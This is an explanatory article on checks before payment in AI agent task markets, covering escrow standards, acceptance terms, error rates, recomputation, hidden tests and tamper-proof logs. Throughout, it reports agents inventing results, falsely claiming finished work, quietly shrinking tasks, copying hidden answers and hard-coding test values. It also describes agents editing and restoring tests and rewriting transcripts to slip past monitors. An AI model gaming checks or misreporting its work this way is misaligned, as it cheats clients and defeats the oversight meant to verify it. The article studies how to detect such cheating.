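# Integrity gates in agent task markets: how checks before payment reduce violations and what they cost honest agents

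## Task markets for AI agents and the check before payment

A task market for AI agents is a marketplace where software agents do paid jobs. A client, which may be a person, a company or another agent, posts a job and puts up the money. A worker agent does the job and submits the result, and is paid only if an evaluator accepts it. An integrity gate is a check that a submission must pass before payment. It is meant to stop workers from collecting money for work they faked, replaced with something cheaper or misreported.

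Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) observe in *Bounded Loops* that most current agent frameworks count a step as done when the agent reports that it is. Task markets need a gate because such a report is a weak basis for payment. The agent gains from a favourable report, and the client often doesn't see the work in progress.

Task markets for AI agents exist, but they are new. The crypto exchange OKX launched a beta version of one, OKX AI, on June 30, 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers use one half of it to list agents with their services and prices. In the other half, agents post work, find another agent to do it and pay on delivery. Payment for standardised services settles instantly with each call. For complex work, an escrow contract locks the funds when the job starts and releases or refunds them depending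 on the verdict. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the marketplace builds on OKX's existing tools for agent wallets and stablecoin payments.

It is less clear how much escrowed work the market handled at launch. *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* says the early activity was in cheap, repeatable calls such as risk checks and market data, and describes escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names an outside firm, GenLayer, as a supplier of dispute-resolution infrastructure. The launch is good evidence that companies are building these markets, but it doesn't show how often agents cheat in them.

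### One job, from posting to payment

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) specifies a minimal job escrow for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It is still a draft, but it already has commercial backing. In *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, OKX announces that it is joining as a co-author and that its own payment protocol will implement the standard. ERC-8183 has three roles, called client, provider (the worker) and evaluator.

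Suppose a client will pay 10 units of currency to have 500 invoices matched to bank payments. A reliable agent tries to do the job, usually succeeds, and reports truthfully. It spends 7 units on computing and data. An adversarial agent seeks payment for work it did not do or did by a forbidden method. It can submit a table of invented matches at no cost.

The client creates a job with a description, an expiry time and the address of an evaluator, which puts the job in the Open state. The client can name a worker immediately or leave the field empty and invite bids. Bidding uses a hook, an optional contract that runs before and after the main steps of a job. Workers sign their bids outside the blockchain, the client picks a worker and price from those bids, and the hook verifies that the worker signed a bid at that price.

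Crapis and colleagues note that the client, who pays, has an incentive to pick the lowest bidder. In the invoice job, the reliable agent loses money if it bids below 7. The adversarial agent has nothing to deliver, so it can bid 6, or even 1, and still profit if nobody checks the work. Price competition without a gate therefore favours the adversarial agent.

If the client chooses the reliable agent at the full price of 10, it pays that sum into escrow and the job becomes Funded. A client that is not also the evaluator can no longer withdraw the money at will, which protects a worker that has begun to spend its 7. The standard also permits a client to act as its own evaluator, which removes this protection because an evaluator may reject a job at any time between funding and the final verdict, and rejection refunds the client.

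When the worker finishes, it submits to the contract a short reference to the table of matches, such as a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), rather than the table itself. The job is now Submitted, and only the evaluator can accept or reject it. If the job expires without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

| State | What can happen next | Where the 10 is |
|---|---|---|
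| Open | Client or worker proposes a price; client funds or cancels the job | With the client |
| Funded | Worker submits; evaluator may reject; refund after expiry | In escrow |
| Submitted | Evaluator accepts or rejects; refund after expiry | In escrow |
| Completed | Nothing, the job is over | With the worker, minus any fee |
| Rejected | Nothing, the job is over | With the client |
| Expired | Nothing, the job is over | With the client |

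The standard provides no appeal. If the evaluator never responds, the worker has spent 7 and receives nothing, just as if the evaluator had rejected the work. OKX proposes adding staged payments, in which each release of funds needs its own approval, so a long job could pass through several gates instead of one.

### Where the gate sits

In ERC-8183, the gate comes between the Submitted and Completed states. The standard specifies who may give the verdict but not what it should be based on. The evaluator may be the client, a third party or a smart contract that runs its own test, such as verifying a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it). A hook can also block acceptance when some condition fails. But the core contract does not require such tests or hooks, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator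 can accept or reject work arbitrarily.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identify the resulting weakness in *SoK*, a survey of the infrastructure for decentralised agent markets. An escrow can work exactly as designed and still pay out on an approval that gives little evidence that the work met the terms. The issue is not limited to Ethereum, since IETF's *VCAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft that works with any payment system, has the same requester, provider, verifier and escrow.

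The gate is easy to confuse with two other safeguards, worker screening and reputation updates. Sun and colleagues divide an agent task into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. The gate is part of verification, whereas clients screen workers at discovery, before work begins, and the market updates reputations at the end. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) similarly separates deciding which agents to admit from deciding whether to accept and pay for their work.

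Screening assesses an agent rather than a particular piece of work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes safety requirements that agents must meet before they enter a market, with certificates and periodic re-certification. A weaker form relies on agents' claims about themselves, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) explains why that fails. In its opening example, a planning agent hires another agent from a public registry to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent advertises this skill but runs on a smaller, cheaper model, and it returns a fluent summary that is wrong about which party indemnifies which. No error message appears, so the planner uses the summary. A more reliable agent would have posted the same advertisement and earned no more, so developers have little reason to invest in reliability.

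Better screening of agents would help, but it cannot replace the check before payment. Sun and colleagues distinguish evidence about how an agent performs on a reference set of tasks from evidence about one deliverable. An agent that does well on average still hands in some bad work, and an adversarial agent can behave well during certification and cheat once money is involved.

Reputation deters cheating because an agent that cheats risks losing future business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly compares the income its reputation will bring with the one-off gain from cheating and starting again with a damaged or new identity. If a new identity is cheap and the agent can quickly rebuild a credible record, the threat of losing its reputation may not be enough to keep it honest. The Block reports that OKX tries to address this by giving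 each agent a single persistent identity across all its jobs. ERC-8183 leaves reputation to a companion standard, ERC-8004.

An agent's reputation also depends on the quality of the gate. Crapis and colleagues recommend that markets record a completed job as a positive signal for the worker and a rejected job as a negative or neutral one. Under this rule, an adversarial agent whose work is accepted by mistake would be paid and gain a better record. A mistaken rejection could make a reliable agent lose its fee and some of its later work.

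### What counts as an integrity gate, and as a violation

Papers use "integrity gate" to mean different things. In *InferenceBench* (2026) it is an AI judge that labels benchmark runs honest or flagged, and in *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) it is a set of eight triggers that set parts of a research agent's score to zero. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) uses the term for automated checks on medical papers drafted with a language model. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) the gates check the consistency of a test dataset rather than an agent's conduct. None of these gates controls a payment. Their results can still be useful to market operators, but a worker with money at stake may behave differently from a model in a benchmark.

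A violation is a submission that breaks the acceptance terms by faking, substituting or misreporting work. The table of invented matches is a violation. If a worker opens every invoice, gets 30 matches wrong and truthfully reports what it did, the result is an honest failure rather than a violation. A client whose terms require correct matches can refuse to pay in either case, but a penalty makes sense only for the invented table.

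The distinction can be hard to apply because the same text can fall into either category. The faulty contract summary would be a violation if the agent had promised to use a larger model, but an honest failure if it had promised only to do its best.

### The two error rates

A submission is conforming if it meets the acceptance terms, whether or not the gate accepts it. The gate can accept or reject both conforming and non-conforming work, so there are four possible outcomes. Two of them are mistakes, because the gate either rejects conforming work or accepts non-conforming work.

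| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforming** | Correct acceptance (1 − β) | False rejection (β) |
| **Non-conforming** | False acceptance (1 − d) | Correct rejection (d) |

The detection rate, d, is the share of non-conforming submissions that the gate rejects. The false-rejection rate, β, is the share of conforming submissions that the gate rejects. In the notation of probability:

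d = P(reject | non-conforming)

β = P(reject | conforming)

These follow the definitions of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who use the false-acceptance rate α = P(pass | defective), so d = 1 − α.

Each rate has its own denominator, which often causes confusion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are non-conforming, and the gate has d = 0.9 and β = 0.05. It correctly rejects 90 submissions and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 conforming ones. An operator who looks only at the rejected submissions will therefore find that a third of them (45 of 135) are conforming, even though the false-rejection rate is 5 percent.

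Both rates also depend on what workers submit. Bhardwaj and colleagues define them for a given gate and distribution of submissions with known true labels. If a gate catches empty tables but misses plausible invented data, its d will be high against lazy cheats and low against careful ones. d also covers all non-conforming submissions, including honest failures, which workers have no reason to disguise. A gate can therefore have a high d by catching honest failures while missing most violations.

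A gate sometimes cannot judge a submission, for instance because one of its own reference files is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues let their gates return "incapacity" as a third answer in such cases. ERC-8183 has no equivalent, so a broken check ends in an arbitrary verdict or in expiry, which refunds the client. A worker with conforming work loses its fee whether the job is wrongly rejected or expires, so a count of false rejections that leaves out expired jobs will understate what the gate costs. Sun and colleagues found in their workflow experiments that some conforming work stayed unaccepted. They require a market both to limit the acceptance of bad work and to give honest workers a way to get good work accepted within the task's time and cost limits.

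Neither rate means much alone, because a gate provides information about the work only if d is higher than β. A gate that rejects everything catches every violation, so it has a perfect d of 1, but its β is also 1 and nobody is paid. A gate that accepts everything has a perfect β of 0, but its d is also 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this the worse of the two because it certifies bad work as finished. If a gate rejects 60 percent of submissions at random, its d of 0.6 might seem respectable, but its β is also 0.6.

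For the invoice job, the table shows the average profit per submission for a reliable agent whose work conforms and for an adversarial agent that submits invented matches, assuming no penalty beyond the lost fee.

| Gate | d | β | Reliable agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Rejects 60 percent by lottery | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3 | 4 |
| Rejects everything | 1 | 1 | −7 | 0 |
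| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With no effective gate, cheating pays more than three times as much as working. The lottery lowers the reward for cheating, but an adversarial agent would still profit from every attempt. It also turns honest work into a loss, so a reliable agent would do better to stay out of the market. The gate that rejects everything removes the profit from cheating, but each reliable agent that takes the job loses 7.

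## Writing acceptance terms that can be checked

A gate can enforce only what the parties wrote down before the work began. ERC-8183 does not specify the basis for the evaluator's verdict, so the parties need acceptance terms that state what the worker must deliver and what the evaluator will check.

*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented purchase. A user asks a shopping agent to replace a laptop charger for no more than $60. The agent pays $45 to an approved merchant, which ships what the agent ordered, so the payment network finds nothing wrong. But the agent ordered a 65-watt charger and the user needed 100 watts. A verifier can catch the error because the terms state the required wattage. With only "a replacement charger" in the terms, the gate would have had no grounds for rejecting it.

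### Stating the obligation

RAILS is a proposed protocol for deciding whether an agent met its obligation and what payment should follow. It starts from a signed, machine-readable contract called an "obligation object". The contract names the parties and the agents allowed to act, describes the task and its scope, lists required and prohibited actions, and sets the acceptance criteria. It also states what evidence the job must produce, who will check it, how each verdict affects payment and when a verdict becomes final. The parties can renegotiate until they sign, but any later change needs a new agreement, so the client can't raise the standard once it has seen the work.

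In the main example in RAILS, a company offers a coding agent $1,500 to stop a payments service from charging customers twice when a message arrives twice. The terms limit changes to one folder and forbid new third-party packages without approval. The existing tests must still pass, and the agent must add a new test for the bug. A program can check most of these conditions, but not an instruction to "fix the bug properly".

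Vague wording is easy to miss in a first draft. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a science paper and a direction for follow-up research, then writes the follow-up paper and submits it with its code and logs. Scientists made 112 edits to the draft task descriptions and grading rubrics. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The revised version requires at least four of the five, and on each of these the new method must match the older methods' final error with at most half the measurements. A worker can plan for that standard, and two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a submission meets it.

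### Naming the evidence

Each criterion needs evidence that someone can actually obtain. RAILS grades evidence by its source, from the worker's own word up to mathematical proof.

| Class of evidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | An unverified statement by the worker | "Issue resolved, no breaking changes" |
| Signed statement | A statement the worker cannot later deny making | The same report with the agent's signature |
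| Witness statement or receipt | A third party's signature, or a record from an outside system with no interest in the result | An engineer's signed approval; a merchant's shipping receipt |
| Attestation | A record from a protected computing environment | A test log signed by a protected machine |
| Proof | A cryptographic or formal proof of correctness | A formal verification certificate |

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan do not rank witness statements against receipts, because the two establish different things. The client sets the minimum class of evidence needed to release the fee, and a verdict based on anything weaker does not count.

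In the software example, the minimum is attestation. The agent fixes the bug but adds a forbidden package and omits it from its self-report. An AI judge relies on the self-report and accepts the work, and a human reviewer approves the code without flagging the package. The protocol discards the judge's verdict because it was based on a self-report, and an automatic check of the package list finds the breach. The company pays $1,300 and keeps $200 to cover removing the package. If the gate could only accept or reject, the company would have had to pay in full despite the breach or pay nothing for a working repair.

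The example is invented, so it can't show how often such a gate would make mistakes. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also acknowledge that a verifier can misjudge strong evidence and that the parties can set the wrong minimum.

The evaluator should check evidence against the client's list of required items, because a worker's own list may be incomplete. In one case that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It built its completion check from the same script, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

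### Forbidden routes and smaller parts

An agent can produce the right answer in a way that defeats the purpose of the job. For example, a client that wants a reusable method for analysing its data gains little if the agent copies the answers from the internet. The terms should therefore specify which sources and methods the agent may not use.

A ban works better if it covers the information itself rather than just one place where an agent might find it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to benchmark tasks that agents had passed by improper means. In one task, three models had found the same reference description in different online repositories. In another, the researchers blocked the known route to a protected test file but left a readable copy elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven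 new attempts. A term that forbids obtaining the reference answer from any source would cover all these cases. A ban on all internet use would cover the online ones too, but it could stop a reliable agent from reading the documentation it needs.

Some jobs are too large or too subjective for a single check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", under which a client delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If part of the job is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting that part until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

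A client who wants a report on grain prices could split the job into collecting the prices, calculating monthly averages and writing a commentary. An evaluator can check the prices against their sources and recalculate the averages. Assessing the commentary still takes judgement, but the client can require that every figure in it come from the checked data.

Splitting tasks has limits. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, to need repeated human feedback. They add that negotiating, writing contracts and checking results can cost more than a small task is worth, so they would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip these steps. Their framework is a proposal, and it is unclear how many real jobs clients could split this finely.

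Under the same proposal, contracts would protect the worker as rigorously as the client, with compensation if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate if outside events change the job.

### Four kinds of violation

Violations fall into four broad kinds, although a single submission can combine several of them.

A worker may falsely claim to have finished. Claude Fable 5 did this, perhaps unintentionally, when it reported completing 41 of 41 runs.

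An agent may also invent results. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a constant, which it chose only because it made the calculated answer start with those characters.

An agent can also pass off a cheaper computation as the one the client ordered, for example by promising a large model and running a small one. Lee and colleagues found a related behaviour in the records of 64 research runs. In 21 of them, the agent, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal. This is a violation if the agent presents the reduced work as the full order. If the agent discloses the change, the client can refuse it or offer a lower price.

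Finally, a worker may reach a correct result by a forbidden method. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent found the hidden answers online, converted them into the required format, and passed all ten tests, earning full marks. Another agent earned the same score by working out the matches from the data it had received.

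A checker who sees only the output cannot tell these two runs apart, because the final file does not record how the agent produced it. Both would pass even a perfect comparison with the correct answers. The forbidden package in the software repair was easier to catch because it left a trace in the delivered code.

The terms therefore need to require evidence of how the work was done, such as a signed execution record. BenchShield collects evidence from the system that hosts the agent and uses it to distinguish runs in which the agent took a shortcut from tasks that only made one available. On human-labelled benchmark runs, it was 96 percent accurate, compared with 36 percent for a detector that used only the agent's transcript. The distinction also protects reliable agents, since an agent can work honestly on a task that contains a shortcut.

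### Honest failure, overconfidence and intent

In one of the research runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's method missed a required efficiency target and did worse than the older method on three other materials. The model reported these shortfalls in its paper, so it was honest about them.

Overconfidence before a job begins is also different from a violation. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six language models to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 software tasks. The models' average estimates ranged from 61.4 to 92.9 percent, while their success rates ranged only from 75.3 to 80.6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was overconfident, predicting 92.9 percent and achieving 80.6 percent. GPT-5.2 achieved the same rate after predicting only 63.2 percent.

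The models also underestimated how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they would need. GPT-5.2 predicted about 2,900 per task and used about 25,000. Some of the error may come from the experiment's design, because the success rates came from separate runs with strong tools and test feedback that the forecasts may not have accounted for. The forecasts improved when Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its record on other tasks.

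These results suggest that a mistaken forecast is weak evidence of dishonesty. They also show why the terms should specify what happens when a worker runs out of budget. If a worker can report unfinished work and collect payment for the completed parts, it has less reason to claim it finished everything.

It is harder to decide what to do when a submission is wrong but the worker's intent is unclear. Luo and colleagues divide passing benchmark runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and unearned violations. To label a run a violation, they require direct evidence of three things:

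- a concrete method of bypassing or manipulating the evaluation, or of misrepresenting the work
- a knowing choice to use that method, unless the act is deceptive in itself
- an actual or intended effect on the grade

One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The work passed, and the researchers called the pass unearned but found no violation. They gave the same label to an agent that retrieved only the opening of an article about artworks, then claimed that the article confirmed a work's place on its list. That claim was unsupported, but nothing showed that the agent had exploited a weakness in the grading.

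A market could treat the second case more strictly. If the terms require a source for every factual claim and forbid workers from claiming checks they did not perform, the false statement is itself a breach, and the evaluator would not have to establish what the agent knew about the grader. Penalties that depend on intent will be less consistent. When two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs, they agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher than the other.

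### How often research agents broke the terms

*Into the Unknown* suggests how common these failures can be on difficult work. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions (84 percent) failed the integrity check, even though the agents had received the rules of conduct in advance. A submission could fail in several ways, so counts for each type of failure overlap.

| Integrity failure | Submissions out of 135 |
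|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claim of completed work | 68 |
| Use of held-out data (reserved for the final test) during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
| Fixed results written into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

Outright fabrication in code was rare. In most failures, the paper's claims did not match what the agent had done, which an evaluator can check only with access to the code and logs. But 128 submissions lacked adequate versions of the files or records that the task required. A gate that depends on such records may have to reject sound work that the worker documented poorly.

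The 84 percent figure does not measure deliberate cheating, because a mismatch between paper and code can also come from carelessness. Under the strict grading, a single failed item also failed the whole submission. But strictness alone does not explain the result, since 104 submissions would still have failed with a pass mark of 90 percent of the items.

The rate also varied greatly by agent. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. These were long research projects with no payment at stake, so the rates could be quite different for simpler, paid jobs.

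### Terms for a data-cleaning job

Suppose a client has 20,000 customer records with inconsistent dates, missing postcodes and duplicate entries. The client can divide the job into parts, each with its own requirement, check and share of the fee. If the terms said only "Clean this file", the evaluator would have to invent a standard later.

| Part | What the worker must do | What the evaluator checks |
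|---|---|---|
| Dates | Write each date as year-month-day; leave ambiguous dates unchanged and list them | A program tests the format and compares each date with the original |
| Postcodes | Fill blanks only from the supplied address table; leave the others blank and list them | A program looks up every blank and every added postcode in the table |
| Duplicates | List the record numbers for each proposed merge; at least 95 percent must be correct | A person reviews 40 merges, drawn at random after submission |
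| Other data | Change nothing else and account for every original record | A program compares the old and new files |

The terms also forbid the worker from guessing missing values, using outside customer data or looking for the client's test answers. The worker runs in an environment that records its file and network access so that compliance can be checked. It must report how many values it changed and what it left unfinished. A knowingly false report, an invented value or the use of a forbidden source counts as a violation. The worker can lose its fee for part of the job if it makes an incorrect merge there in good faith, but it does not incur a penalty.

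How the terms treat blanks matters. Suppose the address table has no postcode for 300 of the records. A reliable agent meets the terms by leaving those fields blank and listing them. If an adversarial agent fills in plausible postcodes, they fail the lookup. If the client had only required a postcode in every row, the gate would have rejected the reliable agent's file and accepted the one with invented postcodes.

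A worker could get a high score by proposing only a few obvious merges, so its list of duplicates must also include at least 45 of 50 pairs the client has already confirmed. The client tells the worker about this test but keeps the pairs outside the worker's environment.

The client must also choose a pass mark for the sample of 40. Suppose a worker proposes 600 merges and 97 percent are correct, which meets the 95 percent requirement. If the gate allows two errors, it will wrongly reject this list about 11 percent of the time. Allowing four errors reduces that to less than 1 percent, but a list with only 85 percent correct merges would then pass about 25 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake but take more of the reviewer's time.

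## Checking work by recomputation and protected records

Most checks in the data-cleaning job need no judgement. A program can look up a postcode or count the changed records, and anyone who runs it again gets the same answer. An evaluator can make similar checks on many other jobs by repeating the computation, running tests the worker has not seen, or comparing the worker's report with a record the worker cannot edit.

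| Check | Fixed before the job | Recorded during the job | Compared afterwards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Input, method, software and hardware | Hashes of the input and output | The worker's output and the evaluator's | A wrong answer that the agreed method really produces |
| Hidden tests | Requirements and a private set of tests | Nothing | What the work does and what it should do | Anything the tests do not exercise, and how the worker got there |
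| Protected record | Permitted actions and the events to log | Commands, file changes and network access | The worker's report and the log | Events outside the log, and bad work done by permitted means |

### Repeating the computation

Recomputation is simplest when the same input always gives the same output. Language models often don't meet this condition, because graphics processors (GPUs) round their arithmetic and can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for removing this variation. The client signs a request that names the model, the software version, the type of GPU and the random seed. The worker runs the model and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. A verifier can then repeat the run and check that the outputs match byte for byte.

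Recomputation would catch the contract-summary agent described earlier if the client's request had named the larger model. But a match shows only that the worker ran the agreed computation. If the larger model also misreads the indemnification clause, the verifier's rerun will repeat the error and the outputs will still match.

Alves and colleagues found that every output matched across 10,000 runs on GPUs of the same type, but none matched between two different types. Although the models' internal scores differed by only about one ten-millionth, an exact comparison fails on any difference. A verifier using a different type of GPU from the submitter's would therefore reject every conforming submission.

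The check also takes a lot of computation. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a proposal for a peer-to-peer market in AI computing, notes that verifying a model's answer takes almost as much work as producing it.

Many agent jobs also use web searches and other tools whose answers change. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tests a looser form of recomputation for such work. The worker commits to hashes of each step's input, output and context, along with the rule for comparing outputs. If a step used live data, the context includes the value the worker received. The verifier can reuse that value but can't confirm that it was genuine. The verifier then repeats the step several times, and a program measures the distance in meaning between the worker's answer and each new one. The work passes if the median distance is at most 0.608.

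On questions not used to set this limit, the rule accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when a model wrote a confident false answer to the right question, the rule accepted it in 27 of 29 trials with five reruns. One such answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. The score mostly reflects what a text is about, and both texts were about the same battles.

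More reruns did not help, because the false answers were already within the limit. Alimoğlu got better results from a limit that depends on how much the reruns differ from one another:

median distance from the worker's answer to the reruns ≤ μ + σ

Here μ is the average distance between pairs of reruns and σ is the standard deviation of those distances. If the reruns nearly agree, the worker's answer must be close to them too. With five reruns, this rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. With three reruns, it wrongly rejected 3 of the 15. The answer about the battles still passed. The samples are small and come from one synthetic pipeline, but the gap between the two kinds of cheating is large. Testing only answers to the wrong question would have made the original gate look almost perfect.

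The client also needs to set the comparison rule before the job starts. Alimoğlu's protocol assumes this but does not enforce it, so a worker could choose a limit that its output meets after seeing the output. Signed acceptance terms would prevent this.

### Tests the worker has not seen

Many jobs have more than one good answer. Two programmers who build the same database will write different code, so an evaluator should test what the code does rather than compare their files. The client writes the tests before the job starts and keeps them outside the worker's environment, and the evaluator runs them on a copy of the finished work. If the client also publishes a hash of the tests at the start, others can detect any later change to them.

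Hidden tests should not add requirements that are missing from the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with both visible and hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests check individual functions, such as joining or grouping tables. The hidden tests use these functions together, as the specification requires. A reference solution passes both sets, which shows that the task is possible.

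The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of cheating, but it also includes honest failures, since an agent may try and fail to make the parts work together.

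*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found the same ambiguity on shorter programming problems. A few solutions passed every visible test and failed exactly one hidden test, but they were written in good faith and would not merit a penalty. In three other cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that did not solve the general problem and still passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

Tests can also pass when the client did not get what it ordered. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and see which passed, but could not read the test code. Eleven of these runs passed at least 221 tests. However, the tests ran on a demonstration page. In seven runs, the agent built some of the required behaviour into that page and left the matching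 part of the library unused or missing. One agent delivered no library, although its final report listed standalone components.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one run, the score on the column-resizing tests stayed at 29 out of 29, so the library was not doing the resizing. In a run with a working library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A gate could also switch off the component the client ordered and check that tests fail.

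Test suites can accept faulty work and reject correct work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 code patches that had passed a popular benchmark, and rejected 2,184 of them (20 percent). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark because of defects, including tests for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Such tests reject work that follows the instructions, and automatically generated tests can have the same fault.

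### Records the worker cannot edit

If the terms restrict how the worker may do the job, the evaluator needs a record of how the work was done. Before the job, the terms list the permitted actions, and the client or market sets up an environment where software outside the worker's control records each command, file change and network connection. The evaluator then compares this log with the rules and with the worker's report.

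In *EPISTEME* (2026), a coding agent declares the purpose of each command, and a program compares the declaration with what happened. If the agent declares a command read-only and the command changes a file, the declaration is false. If the agent openly edits a protected test, the program only flags the edit for review, because the test may have been wrong. The review gives a reliable agent a chance to explain an unusual step.

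A log's value as evidence depends heavily on who writes it. A digital signature can show that nobody changed an entry after signing it, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *Hearsay* (2026), an audit of agent software, likewise does not treat a log as independently checkable if only the software that wrote it has signed it.

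### Paying on proof of execution

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a system that links such evidence to payment. Before the job, signed documents set the client's request, the price and the limits on payment. An "agent contract" lists the proofs the worker must supply, and the client's money goes into escrow.

During the job, the TLSNotary protocol produces cryptographic receipts for data sent over secure web connections. The receipts cover task assignment, calls to an AI model and calls to outside tools. A protected computing environment can attest that the agent ran inside it. The agent also carries an authorisation token with a hash of its prompt and tool settings, which makes it harder to substitute a different agent.

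Validators afterwards check the receipts, which the system combines with the token and attestation into a "proof of task execution". The escrow contract pays the worker if the proof meets the listed requirements and refunds the client if verification fails or takes too long.

The amount of evidence required depends on the value of the job. For jobs below $10, the system relies mainly on the token and may skip the full web receipts. Jobs between $10 and $1,000 need the standard proof. Above $1,000, the system requires several notaries or an attestation from a protected environment.

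A proof of this kind can expose a worker that never called the required service, but it can't show that the result is good. A worker can send the right documents to the right model and return a poor summary with every receipt valid. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that "lazy" or "hallucinated" output could pass their technical checks, and they plan to assess the output's meaning as well.

Their paper argues that the design is secure by working through four attacks, such as faking a deposit or trying to withdraw money without a proof, and explaining which component should stop each one. It includes no experiment with honest or dishonest workers, so both d and β are unknown. For example, a failed notary connection could cost a reliable agent its fee, but the paper doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

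### Truthgate's test of a protected record

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured both kinds of error for a protected record, although the agents were doing unpaid coding tasks. It is usually hard to know whether an agent earned a pass, so Ghosh used impossible tasks from an existing benchmark. In one variant, a test requires an answer that contradicts the task description. In another, the tests contradict each other. No program that follows the description can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Ghosh used the original versions of the tasks to check how the gate handles honest work.

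Each agent worked in a container without internet access. A program outside the container signed a record of every tool call, and the operating system counted attempts to use the network. After the container stopped, the host computer copied the files and ran the original, correct tests on the copy.

| Model | Cheats on impossible tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
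| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

In every cheat, the agent added a special case to its code that returned the answer the faulty test required. No model passed the tasks with contradictory tests, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

Ghosh then applied fixed rules to the record to detect edited tests, forbidden file access, network attempts and test values copied into the solution. The rules caught 27 of 55 cheats (49 percent), a total that includes nine cheats by agents that knew a reviewer would check their work. They also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes (2.5 percent). In all five, the agent had tried to use the network. That would break terms that forbid such attempts, but it doesn't mean the agent faked its work.

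Sonnet 5.5, an AI judge from the same family as the agents, read the full record and caught all 55 cheats, but it also flagged five honest passes. The fixed rules missed special cases that did not contain the exact test values, whereas the judge could interpret what the code did. The rules did much better on cheats that Ghosh had scripted, catching 119 of 140. An operator who tested the gate only on the scripted cheats would have overestimated its detection rate on real agents.

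The record did reveal some events that were not visible in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test and restored it before finishing, so the final files looked untouched. In a separate demonstration, a scripted agent rewrote its own transcript to hide two actions. A simple text-matching judge missed them when it read the transcript, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never tried to alter its transcript in 40 runs where it could have. Ghosh concludes that a judge is still needed and should read the protected record.

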